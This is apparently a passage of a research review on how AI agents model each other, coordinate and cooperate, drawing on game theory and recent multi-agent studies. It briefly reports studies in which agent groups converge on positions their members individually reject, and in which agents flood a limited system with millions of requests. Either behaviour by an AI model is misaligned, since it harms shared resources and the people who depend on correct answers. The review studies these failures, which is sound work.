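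These models are now old, and later ones did better. LLAMA-3 70B cut its regret to 0.213 when it reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers then told it the opponent's next move, so it no longer had to predict, but its regret was still 0.238. Stressing in the prompt that it should maximise its reward lowered this to 0.153, and leaving out the payoff table lowered it further, to 0.103. The learning program, which started with no knowledge of the payoffs or the opponent, still did better. The researchers think the model had trouble reasoning over the long text of the rules and past rounds. They say further training on the game would easily fix the problem, but services built on language models rarely retrain the model for each partner.

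The reasoning model in the last row of the table, which had been trained to work through problems at length, reversed the pattern. It beat the learning program while predicting fewer than two thirds of the moves, and would have done much worse if it had acted on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues call this puzzling and wonder whether training for reasoning had damaged the ability to predict. They also asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts, which may matter because the model didn't have to reach both in the same way.

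The model played well only with certain partners. When its partner reacted to its moves, in the style of tit-for-tat, the model's regret in rock, paper, scissors rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the learning program. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, the model adapted to such partners better than the program did, with a regret of 0.045 compared with 0.468.

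### Agents that know different things

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated household. Two to four agents, usually three, have to move objects, but each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet is the right one, while only another can reach it. The tasks also specify who should know what. They may require agent A to know that agent B knows a fact, and they go up to three levels of this nesting.

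The functional score depends on whether all the objects end up where they should be. For the literal score, the researchers ask each agent at the end what another agent knows, for example what state that agent thinks the fridge is in.

On the hard tasks, none of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, completed any task in all three attempts, so each scored 0.0% on the strict functional measure. The models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, but that figure is an average over single attempts. Measured the same way, functional success ranged from 3.3% to 8.3% and averaged about 5%. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a model would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000, so the strict zero adds little information beyond the 5% average. The gap between 45% and 5% is still large, but some gap would appear even if agents used everything they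 knew, because completing a task takes many correct choices by several agents.

The researchers ran every candidate task with all private information revealed and kept only those that agents could then complete, to rule out the possibility that agents failed because they couldn't find their way around or handle the objects. They also reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to how agents handled knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet was the target but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, the only agent that knew the right table sent its first message to an agent it couldn't reach, then sent the reachable one an irrelevant fact. Other agents repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter.

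EnactToM shows that the models of early 2026 can identify what a partner knows and fail to use it, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work because the test selects for failures. A coding agent wrote the tasks, working mostly from examples that leading models had already failed. These made up 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. On the standard set, the two Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering the belief questions. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts and got 27.5% on the belief questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both.

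### Memorised games and altered payoffs

The main objection to testing language models with games is that their training text contains decades of writing on games such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock, paper, scissors, so a model may recall the textbook answer without considering the other player. This could make a model look better than it is, or worse if, for example, it recalls that one should play rock, paper and scissors equally often and does so against an opponent that only plays rock.

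Changing the payoffs helps separate recall from reasoning. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator pays 2 instead of 5. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is still worth 3p, but defecting is now worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1. Cooperating is better whenever p is above 0.5, but a model that recognises the game and recalls that rational players defect will defect anyway.

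*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two 2026 studies of this kind. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of well-known games and found that models kept playing the traditional strategy even when the change had moved the equilibrium. Nie and colleagues replaced named games with randomly drawn payoff tables, and performance fell dramatically. Random tables may simply be harder to reason about, so the first result is stronger evidence that models rely on recall. In Han and colleagues' work on payoff scaling, models made the opposite error, changing their behaviour although the best strategy had stayed the same.

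### Games that reveal depth of reasoning

Recall makes it especially hard to measure how many steps ahead a model reasons. In level-k theory, a level-0 player makes a starting choice, and a player at each higher level plays the best response to the level below. An observer can infer a player's level from its move only if every level makes a different move, a property Zhang and Sarkar call level-k distinguishability.

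In many standard games, a player's move doesn't show its level of reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects, and in the stag hunt, every higher level copies level 0. Other researchers have used a negotiation game about dividing a pool of items, which has a similar problem. Suppose there are ten identical items and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player then claims the remaining three, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of three, claims seven again. A claim of seven could therefore come from a player that reasons two steps ahead or from one that doesn't reason at all. The game of guessing two thirds of the average does separate the levels, but its answers appear widely in the literature, so a model may have memorized them.

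Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed a new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. A player receives the number it chose, plus 10 if that number is exactly 3 below its left neighbour's, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above its right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20.

| Level | Expects both neighbours to choose | Best response | Payoff it expects |
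|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 17 + 10 = 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 11 + 10 = 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 15 + 10 = 25 |

The pattern of subtracting 3 ends at level 4. Choosing 8, which is 3 below the left neighbour, would pay 18, while choosing 20 pays 20 even without a bonus. The better choice is now 18, which earns the smaller bonus. The sequence continues with 12, 19, 16 and 13 before it returns to 20 at level 10. A model that noticed the first few steps and kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 at level 4, which is not the correct choice at any level.

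The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on this game and on modified versions of three older ones. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the exact right number in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, mainly because it stopped one step short at the deeper levels. The models' errors usually came from taking the wrong number of steps and seldom from working out a best response incorrectly.

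Reasoning one step too few can greatly reduce a player's payoff. If the neighbours in the ring are at level 5 and choose 15, the best reply is 12, which earns 22. A player one level short of that reply also chooses 15 and earns 15, less than the 20 it could have earned by ignoring the other players.

Success in a new game with an irregular sequence is good evidence that models can do more than recall answers. But for opponents at level 4 and above, the prompt named the level and explained that each level best-responds to the one below. So the high scores show that models can carry out the procedure, which is easier than deciding how deeply a real opponent is thinking. Because the wording changed at level 4, we also can't tell whether Sonnet's errors came from the new wording or the greater depth.

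### Inferring the depth from past moves

In a second condition, the models could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of reading a description. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with a logit rule, so the opponent sometimes chose a different move from the one its level prescribes. The table gives the range across the four models at the lowest of three noise settings.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Only 30 past moves available |
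|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply, though unevenly across games, when a model has to infer the level. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy improved in the first two games.

Much of the drop probably comes from the scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most typical move, but the best response to a noisy opponent can be different. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim part of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of its claim and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent typically claims 19, so the study counts 18 as the correct reply. But under the study's noise rule, this opponent claims 19 only about 41% of the time and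 usually claims less otherwise. Against that mix, claiming 18 earns about 5.9 on average and claiming 15 earns about 10.5, so a player using fictitious play, which best-responds to how often the opponent has made each move, would earn more than the "correct" reply does but score zero.

The same thing happens in the all-pay auction, where both bidders pay their bids and the higher one wins the prize. Because the opponent sometimes bids above its usual level, the best reply at most levels is one higher than the answer the study counts as correct. That fits the models' results, since 78% to 90% of their answers were within one level of the study's answer.

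One apparent failure to act on a prediction has a similar explanation. In the modified 11–20 game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's. At the deepest level tested, the models correctly identified an opponent that typically chose 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they picked 70 instead of 50. Under the noise rule, this opponent chooses 52 about 76% of the time, so choosing 50 earns about 68 on average, less than the 70 the models got by choosing 70.

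The models may have really failed against opponents that don't reason at all. They correctly stated what the opponent would do, but then went several steps past the right reply. All four models were also more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was anticipating their choice. Given the scoring, this may mean only that they were answering the level-k question the researchers intended.

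### Revising a forecast during a game

An opponent can change during a game, so a model that starts at the right level may need to move to another. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for such changes in level in a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a token in the common pot gives 0.4 to each of the four. Each contributed token therefore lowers the player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and each raised its contributions slightly on average.

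When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, it added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, much as people do. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in a game with no fixed end than in one with a known number of rounds. But it didn't contribute less in a round that the prompt announced as final, when nobody could respond any more, with one exception that Teo treats as noise. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for a type of game and keep to it.

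The steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because each group was made up of copies of one model with the same settings. If four copies each expect the others to contribute about 12 tokens and all contribute 12, they have no reason to change. Human groups include free riders, who give the rest a reason to cut back. The final round is a better test, but the result may not extend to stronger models. Teo's working draft covers only models from one older family, with at most 32 billion parameters each, and it cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which larger models did defect in the last round.

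### Predicting an unfamiliar AI agent

Agents that buy and sell for their users will often face another agent whose model and instructions they can't see. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) measured how well a few earlier games reveal what such an agent will do next. The study used 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition, using prompts, fixed rules and control programs around the same small group of Gemini models. The agents exchanged messages while either dividing a sum of money or haggling over a price.

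The researchers compared two ways of predicting whether an agent would accept an offer. In the first, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the agent's earlier games and asked it to predict the agent's decision. In the second, they put each decision in a row of a table, with columns for the offers so far, the state of the game and the dialogue. A model trained to make predictions from tables then used the agent's rows together with rows from 13 other AI agents. They also ran a small language model on each game, discarded its answer and added its internal activations to the table.

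Each score is how often the method rated an offer the agent accepted as more likely to be accepted than one it rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. In the money-dividing game, the best version of the table method scored 0.67 with no earlier games from the agent and 0.83 with sixteen. In haggling, it scored 0.81 with none and 0.85 with sixteen, so most of its accuracy there came from data on other agents. With sixteen games, asking Gemini directly scored about 0.77 in the money-dividing game and 0.79 in haggling.

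Direct questions worked even worse for predicting the size of an agent's next offer. In the money-dividing game, Gemini's forecasts were typically less accurate than always guessing the average, even after sixteen games. The table method was typically off by $473 when the sum to be divided was $10,000.

The small model's activations were more useful than its stated probabilities. Language models may therefore contain information about what another agent will do that they don't express when asked, so belief questions could understate how well they can predict. The study used agents with closely related base models and counted successive versions from the same team as different agents, so an unfamiliar agent built on another company's model might be harder to predict. The study also tested only prediction, not whether an agent could use these forecasts to bargain for better deals.

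## How do agents with a shared goal coordinate without a plan?

Two agents with the same goal can still fail if there are several equally good ways to reach it and each agent picks a different one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each name a number from 1 to 100 without talking, and win a prize if the numbers match. In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is best for both hunters. Here, all 100 matching pairs are equilibria with the same payoff, so the payoffs give neither agent a reason to prefer any number. Agents that choose at random match 1% of the time.

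### Focal points

People do much better than 1% at this game because many say 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, such as being in the middle, at one end, or the only one of their kind. A focal point works only if both agents notice the same thing and expect each other to notice it.

Aharon and colleagues measure agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players made the same choice. If seven of ten players pick one option and three pick another, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or about 0.53. With four options, random choice would give about 0.25, so these players agree roughly twice as often as they would by chance.

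In one study, more than 20 language models answered multiple-choice questions from older experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions asked players just to pick an answer, some to guess what a partner would pick, and some to try to match the partner. When told only to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the central option and people also used other cues.

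A player told only to pick isn't trying to match anyone, so the models' lead in that condition reflects how alike they are rather than skill at predicting a partner. The seven models in the main comparison came from only three families, and the study found that using models from the same family substantially raises agreement.

More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Asking for the option that people would find most salient had little effect, but asking for the one most culturally relevant to people raised the models' performance to human level or above. The models evidently had the cultural knowledge but didn't use it unprompted.

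### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Agents with a common history can rely on a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Driving on the left, for example, sustains itself because keeping left is each driver's best response as long as everyone expects it.

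Reinforcement learning agents usually acquire conventions through self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. This works well for chess and poker, but in a cooperative game, separate training runs may reach different equilibria.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, since that scores highest with the training partner. But separate runs settle on different levers, so two strangers trained this way score only 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11. Both would do better pulling the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

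Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, leads agents to that lever. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. An ordinary self-play agent looks for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all symmetries φ. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each agent in every episode. In the lever game it can shuffle the nine full-paying levers but can't swap any of them with the tenth. An agent that always pulls lever 4 therefore meets a partner that pulls any of the nine with equal probability and earns 0.11, while pulling the tenth lever earns 0.9. Signals that depend on an arbitrary label stop paying off during training, so the agents don't learn them.

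Hu and colleagues then tried this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. One self-play agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The researchers trained twelve agents with each method.

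| Training method | Average score with its training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents seemed equally good until they played with unfamiliar partners. Other-play made a large difference, but so did the extra prediction task, which encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Other-play stops agents from giving a particular colour a secret meaning, but they can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the agents did so.

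Hu and colleagues also tried to get agents to cooperate with strangers through level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchies and training in populations, but none of these produced high scores. This makes sense for the levers, because if a partner's starting choice is arbitrary, an agent that thinks one step further ahead just copies that choice.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training, so a high score with similar agents didn't mean it could play well with people.

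### What followed other-play

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that other-play can have several best policies that don't work together. Suppose there are three levers, two with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. Pulling one of the levers with a reward of 1 earns 0.5 on average, because the relabelled partner picks the same one half the time, and pulling the third lever also earns 0.5. One training run may produce the first policy and another the second, and the two resulting agents earn nothing together. Treutlein and colleagues added a rule for breaking such ties and proved that the result is optimal for the formal problem. But they concluded that the formal problem doesn't capture the real aim, which was to coordinate with strangers without arbitrary tie-breaking.

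According to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), most later methods either modify self-play so that it depends less on a single convention or expose an agent to many different partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a way of varying both the partners and the surroundings. In the five original kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with earlier methods, whether their partners were separately trained agents or programs that imitate human players.

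Other-play doesn't help when all ten levers give the same reward, because no lever stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets each agent observe what the other is attending to during the game. An agent that notices its partner attending to lever 4 can choose it too. Two programs from rival companies usually couldn't use this method, because they couldn't observe each other's attention.

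### Language models that invent a convention

Language models read a description of the game, and its wording can serve as a focal point or mislead them. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both score 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also drop out for a small reward.

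Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 10 − 5 = 5. If Bob bases his guess on the light, and q is the probability that he reads it the way Alice means it, signalling has an expected payoff of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. This exceeds 5 only if q is above 0.75. The game gives Bob no reason to read the light as cat rather than dog, so q is about one half and Alice should remove the wall.

Most of the models signalled anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that the choice was arbitrary, then decided that turning the light on usually means the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided the "natural convention" was dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, so the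 ability to find the right answer doesn't simply grow with a model's size. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

A model that always thinks the same convention is natural should at least do well with a copy of itself, and Gemini 3 Pro did. But when Hayler and colleagues told other models that they were playing with an identical copy, those models did worse. The share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It turned the light on for both animals instead, relying on a convention that it and its copy didn't share.

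The proposed remedy is to give every agent the same short text of general coordination principles. With this text, the models consistently took the safe 5. Developers would have to agree on the text in advance, but not on what to do in any particular game. Other-play similarly requires them to agree only on a training method.

### Groups that follow the majority

Agents that can see one another's choices don't have to coordinate on the first try, because they can revise their own. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how well such agents coordinate in groups of up to 1,000. They used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and each group consisted of copies of one model.

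The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) tested whether groups of AI agents reach agreement without being asked to. Half the agents in a group started with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and gained nothing by agreeing. Groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, after at most about ten choices per agent, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

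Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the number of agents that support it minus the number that support the other, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. The formula is also the logit rule for noisy choice, with the lead in place of utility and β in place of the precision λ.

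In a group of 50 where 30 agents support k and 20 support z, m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. The lead grows only if the next agent chooses k with a probability above 60%, k's current share.

| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent chooses k | Where the group tends to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Close to an even split |
| 1.5 | 65% | About 46 agents against 4 |
| 3 | 77% | Full agreement |

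The middle row shows that a group can have a stable majority and still not agree. When a group is nearly unanimous, each agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive. The threshold is about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. When β is below the threshold, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group.

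Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force gets weaker as the group grows. Above a certain size, it is too weak for the group to coordinate. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports the published study's limits as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown.

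Weak models failed to follow the majority even though they could identify it. When De Marzo and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 Turbo a plain list of 51 letters and asked which was more frequent, it was right 95% of the time. The limits are still approximate, because two of five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula doesn't describe well. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

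The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group, but people in such groups have to maintain relationships, while these agents only read a list of letters. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo cautions that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and that the study doesn't test whether agents can divide up work or reason about each other's intentions.

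Following the majority is useful when both options are equally good and harmful when one is wrong. In a follow-up preprint that Dolan describes, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen them. They gave in more often to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots".

### Conventions that grow out of pairs

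De Marzo's agents see the whole group at once. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether a convention also forms when each agent sees only its own encounters. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters and didn't know that they belonged to a group.

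Every group settled on a single letter, by round 15 with three of the four models and later with Llama 2. In a version with two letters, agents running one Llama model kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. The groups converged because a letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches, so more agents keep it.

Groups as large as 200 agents also reached agreement, while some of De Marzo's groups stopped doing so at 30 or 80. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but this suggests that De Marzo's limits are specific to agents with no memory and nothing to gain from agreeing. Agents with a reason to agree may manage it in larger groups, as De Marzo also expects.

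The letters had no meaning, yet some won far more often than others, even in models that showed no preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents react to failure. With the letters Q and M, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. Testing single agents with no history would miss this bias, but a group amplifies it until every agent chooses M.

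*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) follows this up across a wide range of group sizes. According to City St George's, a London university involved in the work, larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became virtually certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words the agents chose between. When the choice was between "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

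Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Laboratory experiments with people had suggested about 25%. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, where it amounts to one agent. Agents in those groups also had a shorter memory, of three encounters, which probably made them easier to convert.

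*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found similar tipping points when the options had meaning, such as positions on environmental policy. According to Dolan, a few stubborn agents could move a group to a position its members would reject individually, and the group stayed there after those agents left. So agreement among many copies is weak evidence that they are right.

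### Coordination on real work

Real projects require agents to do different things that fit together, which is harder than choosing the same letter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments on this kind of coordination with the company's Claude models.

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws. They all had the same instructions, but they could talk on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With the model Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21.

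These totals make the swarm's advantage look much larger than it was. The swarm processed 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, while the independent agents processed 6.5 million. The swarm still found more flaws per million tokens, about 9.9 compared with 3.2. But the independent agents had to stay within the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside them. In those directories alone, the swarm found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

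The swarm built its own tools, and its members specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But it found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat independent search. Testing that would require 45 agents with the same budget and freedom to explore as the swarm, but no forum.

In a large software project, one agent's change can break another's, whereas a missed flaw doesn't affect anyone else's work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes to the shared code as pull requests, which take effect only once someone merges them.

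With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files and so rarely conflicted with the others. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games they built were bad, so smoother collaboration didn't lead to a better product.

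The hidden-profile task tests whether agents can pool what they know. Groups of four discussed a decision between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the better one. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36% of trials, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

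If four agents each chose by tossing a coin, a majority would pick the better option 31% of the time, so most of these discussions achieved little or did harm. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows and either don't mention what only they know or drop it once the others seem to agree. An agent that strongly follows the majority is at a disadvantage here because the majority starts out wrong.

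### When being alike helps and when it hurts

Agents that share a model and a prompt tend to make the same choice, which helps when they need to match, as in Schelling's game, but not when they need to choose differently. In one of Anthropic's early game-building runs, 30 agents started at the same moment. Branches, which are separate lines of work on the code, need different names, but 18 of the agents created one called "mvp-game-loop". They could have picked almost any name, yet two agents chosen at random had at least a 35% chance of having picked the same one.

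The delivery robots that kept choosing the same door had this problem too. Identical agents with the same information can't take different roles by reasoning harder, because each reaches the same conclusion. Something has to differ between them, such as a random draw or an assigned number. In one of Hayler and colleagues' tests, two agents meet in a narrow tunnel and one has to give way. They note that Waymo's self-driving cars have had trouble with such ties.

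In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity to one another, but that is probably only part of the cause. If asking more often helps an agent whatever the others do, then even very different agents would have a reason to flood the system.

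Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and often different developers. It also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that the forum's success would depend on the model and the instructions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents could talk to each other, but each had to make something impressive on its own. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

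## When does repeated interaction lead agents with different interests to cooperate?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best by defecting whatever it predicts the other will do, since it scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If the two agents will meet again, however, each can respond to what the other did, and an agent that defects may lose more in later rounds than it gains in this one.

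### How much the future must count

The simplest policy that uses this threat is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. For an agent that values all points equally, δ is the probability that there will be a next round. Two grim-trigger agents earn 3 in every round, which is worth

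3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects against grim trigger gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A bigger temptation raises this threshold and a harsher punishment lowers it.

The calculation assumes that the other agent is playing grim trigger. Suppose an agent gives this a probability of p and thinks the other will otherwise always defect. If it plays grim trigger against a defector, it loses only 1 point, in the first round. The table shows how large p must be to justify that risk.

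| Chance of another round (δ) | Cooperating with grim trigger | Defecting against grim trigger | Cooperation pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | Never |

If the game is likely to last long enough, the choice between these two policies is therefore a stag hunt. The longer it is likely to last, the less the agents need to trust each other to cooperate.

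### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises this result. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *CoopEval*. For any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the single game, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players get that outcome every round, provided another round is likely enough. Everyone plays their part until somebody deviates, and then everyone switches to the single-game equilibrium. The threat is credible because switching is each player's best response once the others have switched.

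The general theorem covers mutual cooperation, but also much less attractive patterns. Suppose that agent B always cooperates, while agent A cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. A averages 4 points a round and B only 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on, which would leave B with 1 point a round. B therefore does better by complying when δ is at least about 0.84, and the pattern is then an equilibrium. Extortion strategies, which hold a partner to a lopsided split, rely on the same incentive.

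Tewolde and colleagues point out that constant defection also remains an equilibrium, however much future payoffs count, because the best response to an agent that always defects is to defect. So the theorem shows only that selfish agents can cooperate.

### Do language models respond to the length of the game?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had 24 agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each against every other. The population started with two agents of each kind. Ten kinds were hand-written programs, such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and two were language models. There were five phases, and the kinds that scored best in one phase had more copies in the next. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a game would end and told the models what that chance was.

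In the tournaments with the newer pair of models, the chance of ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Only 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

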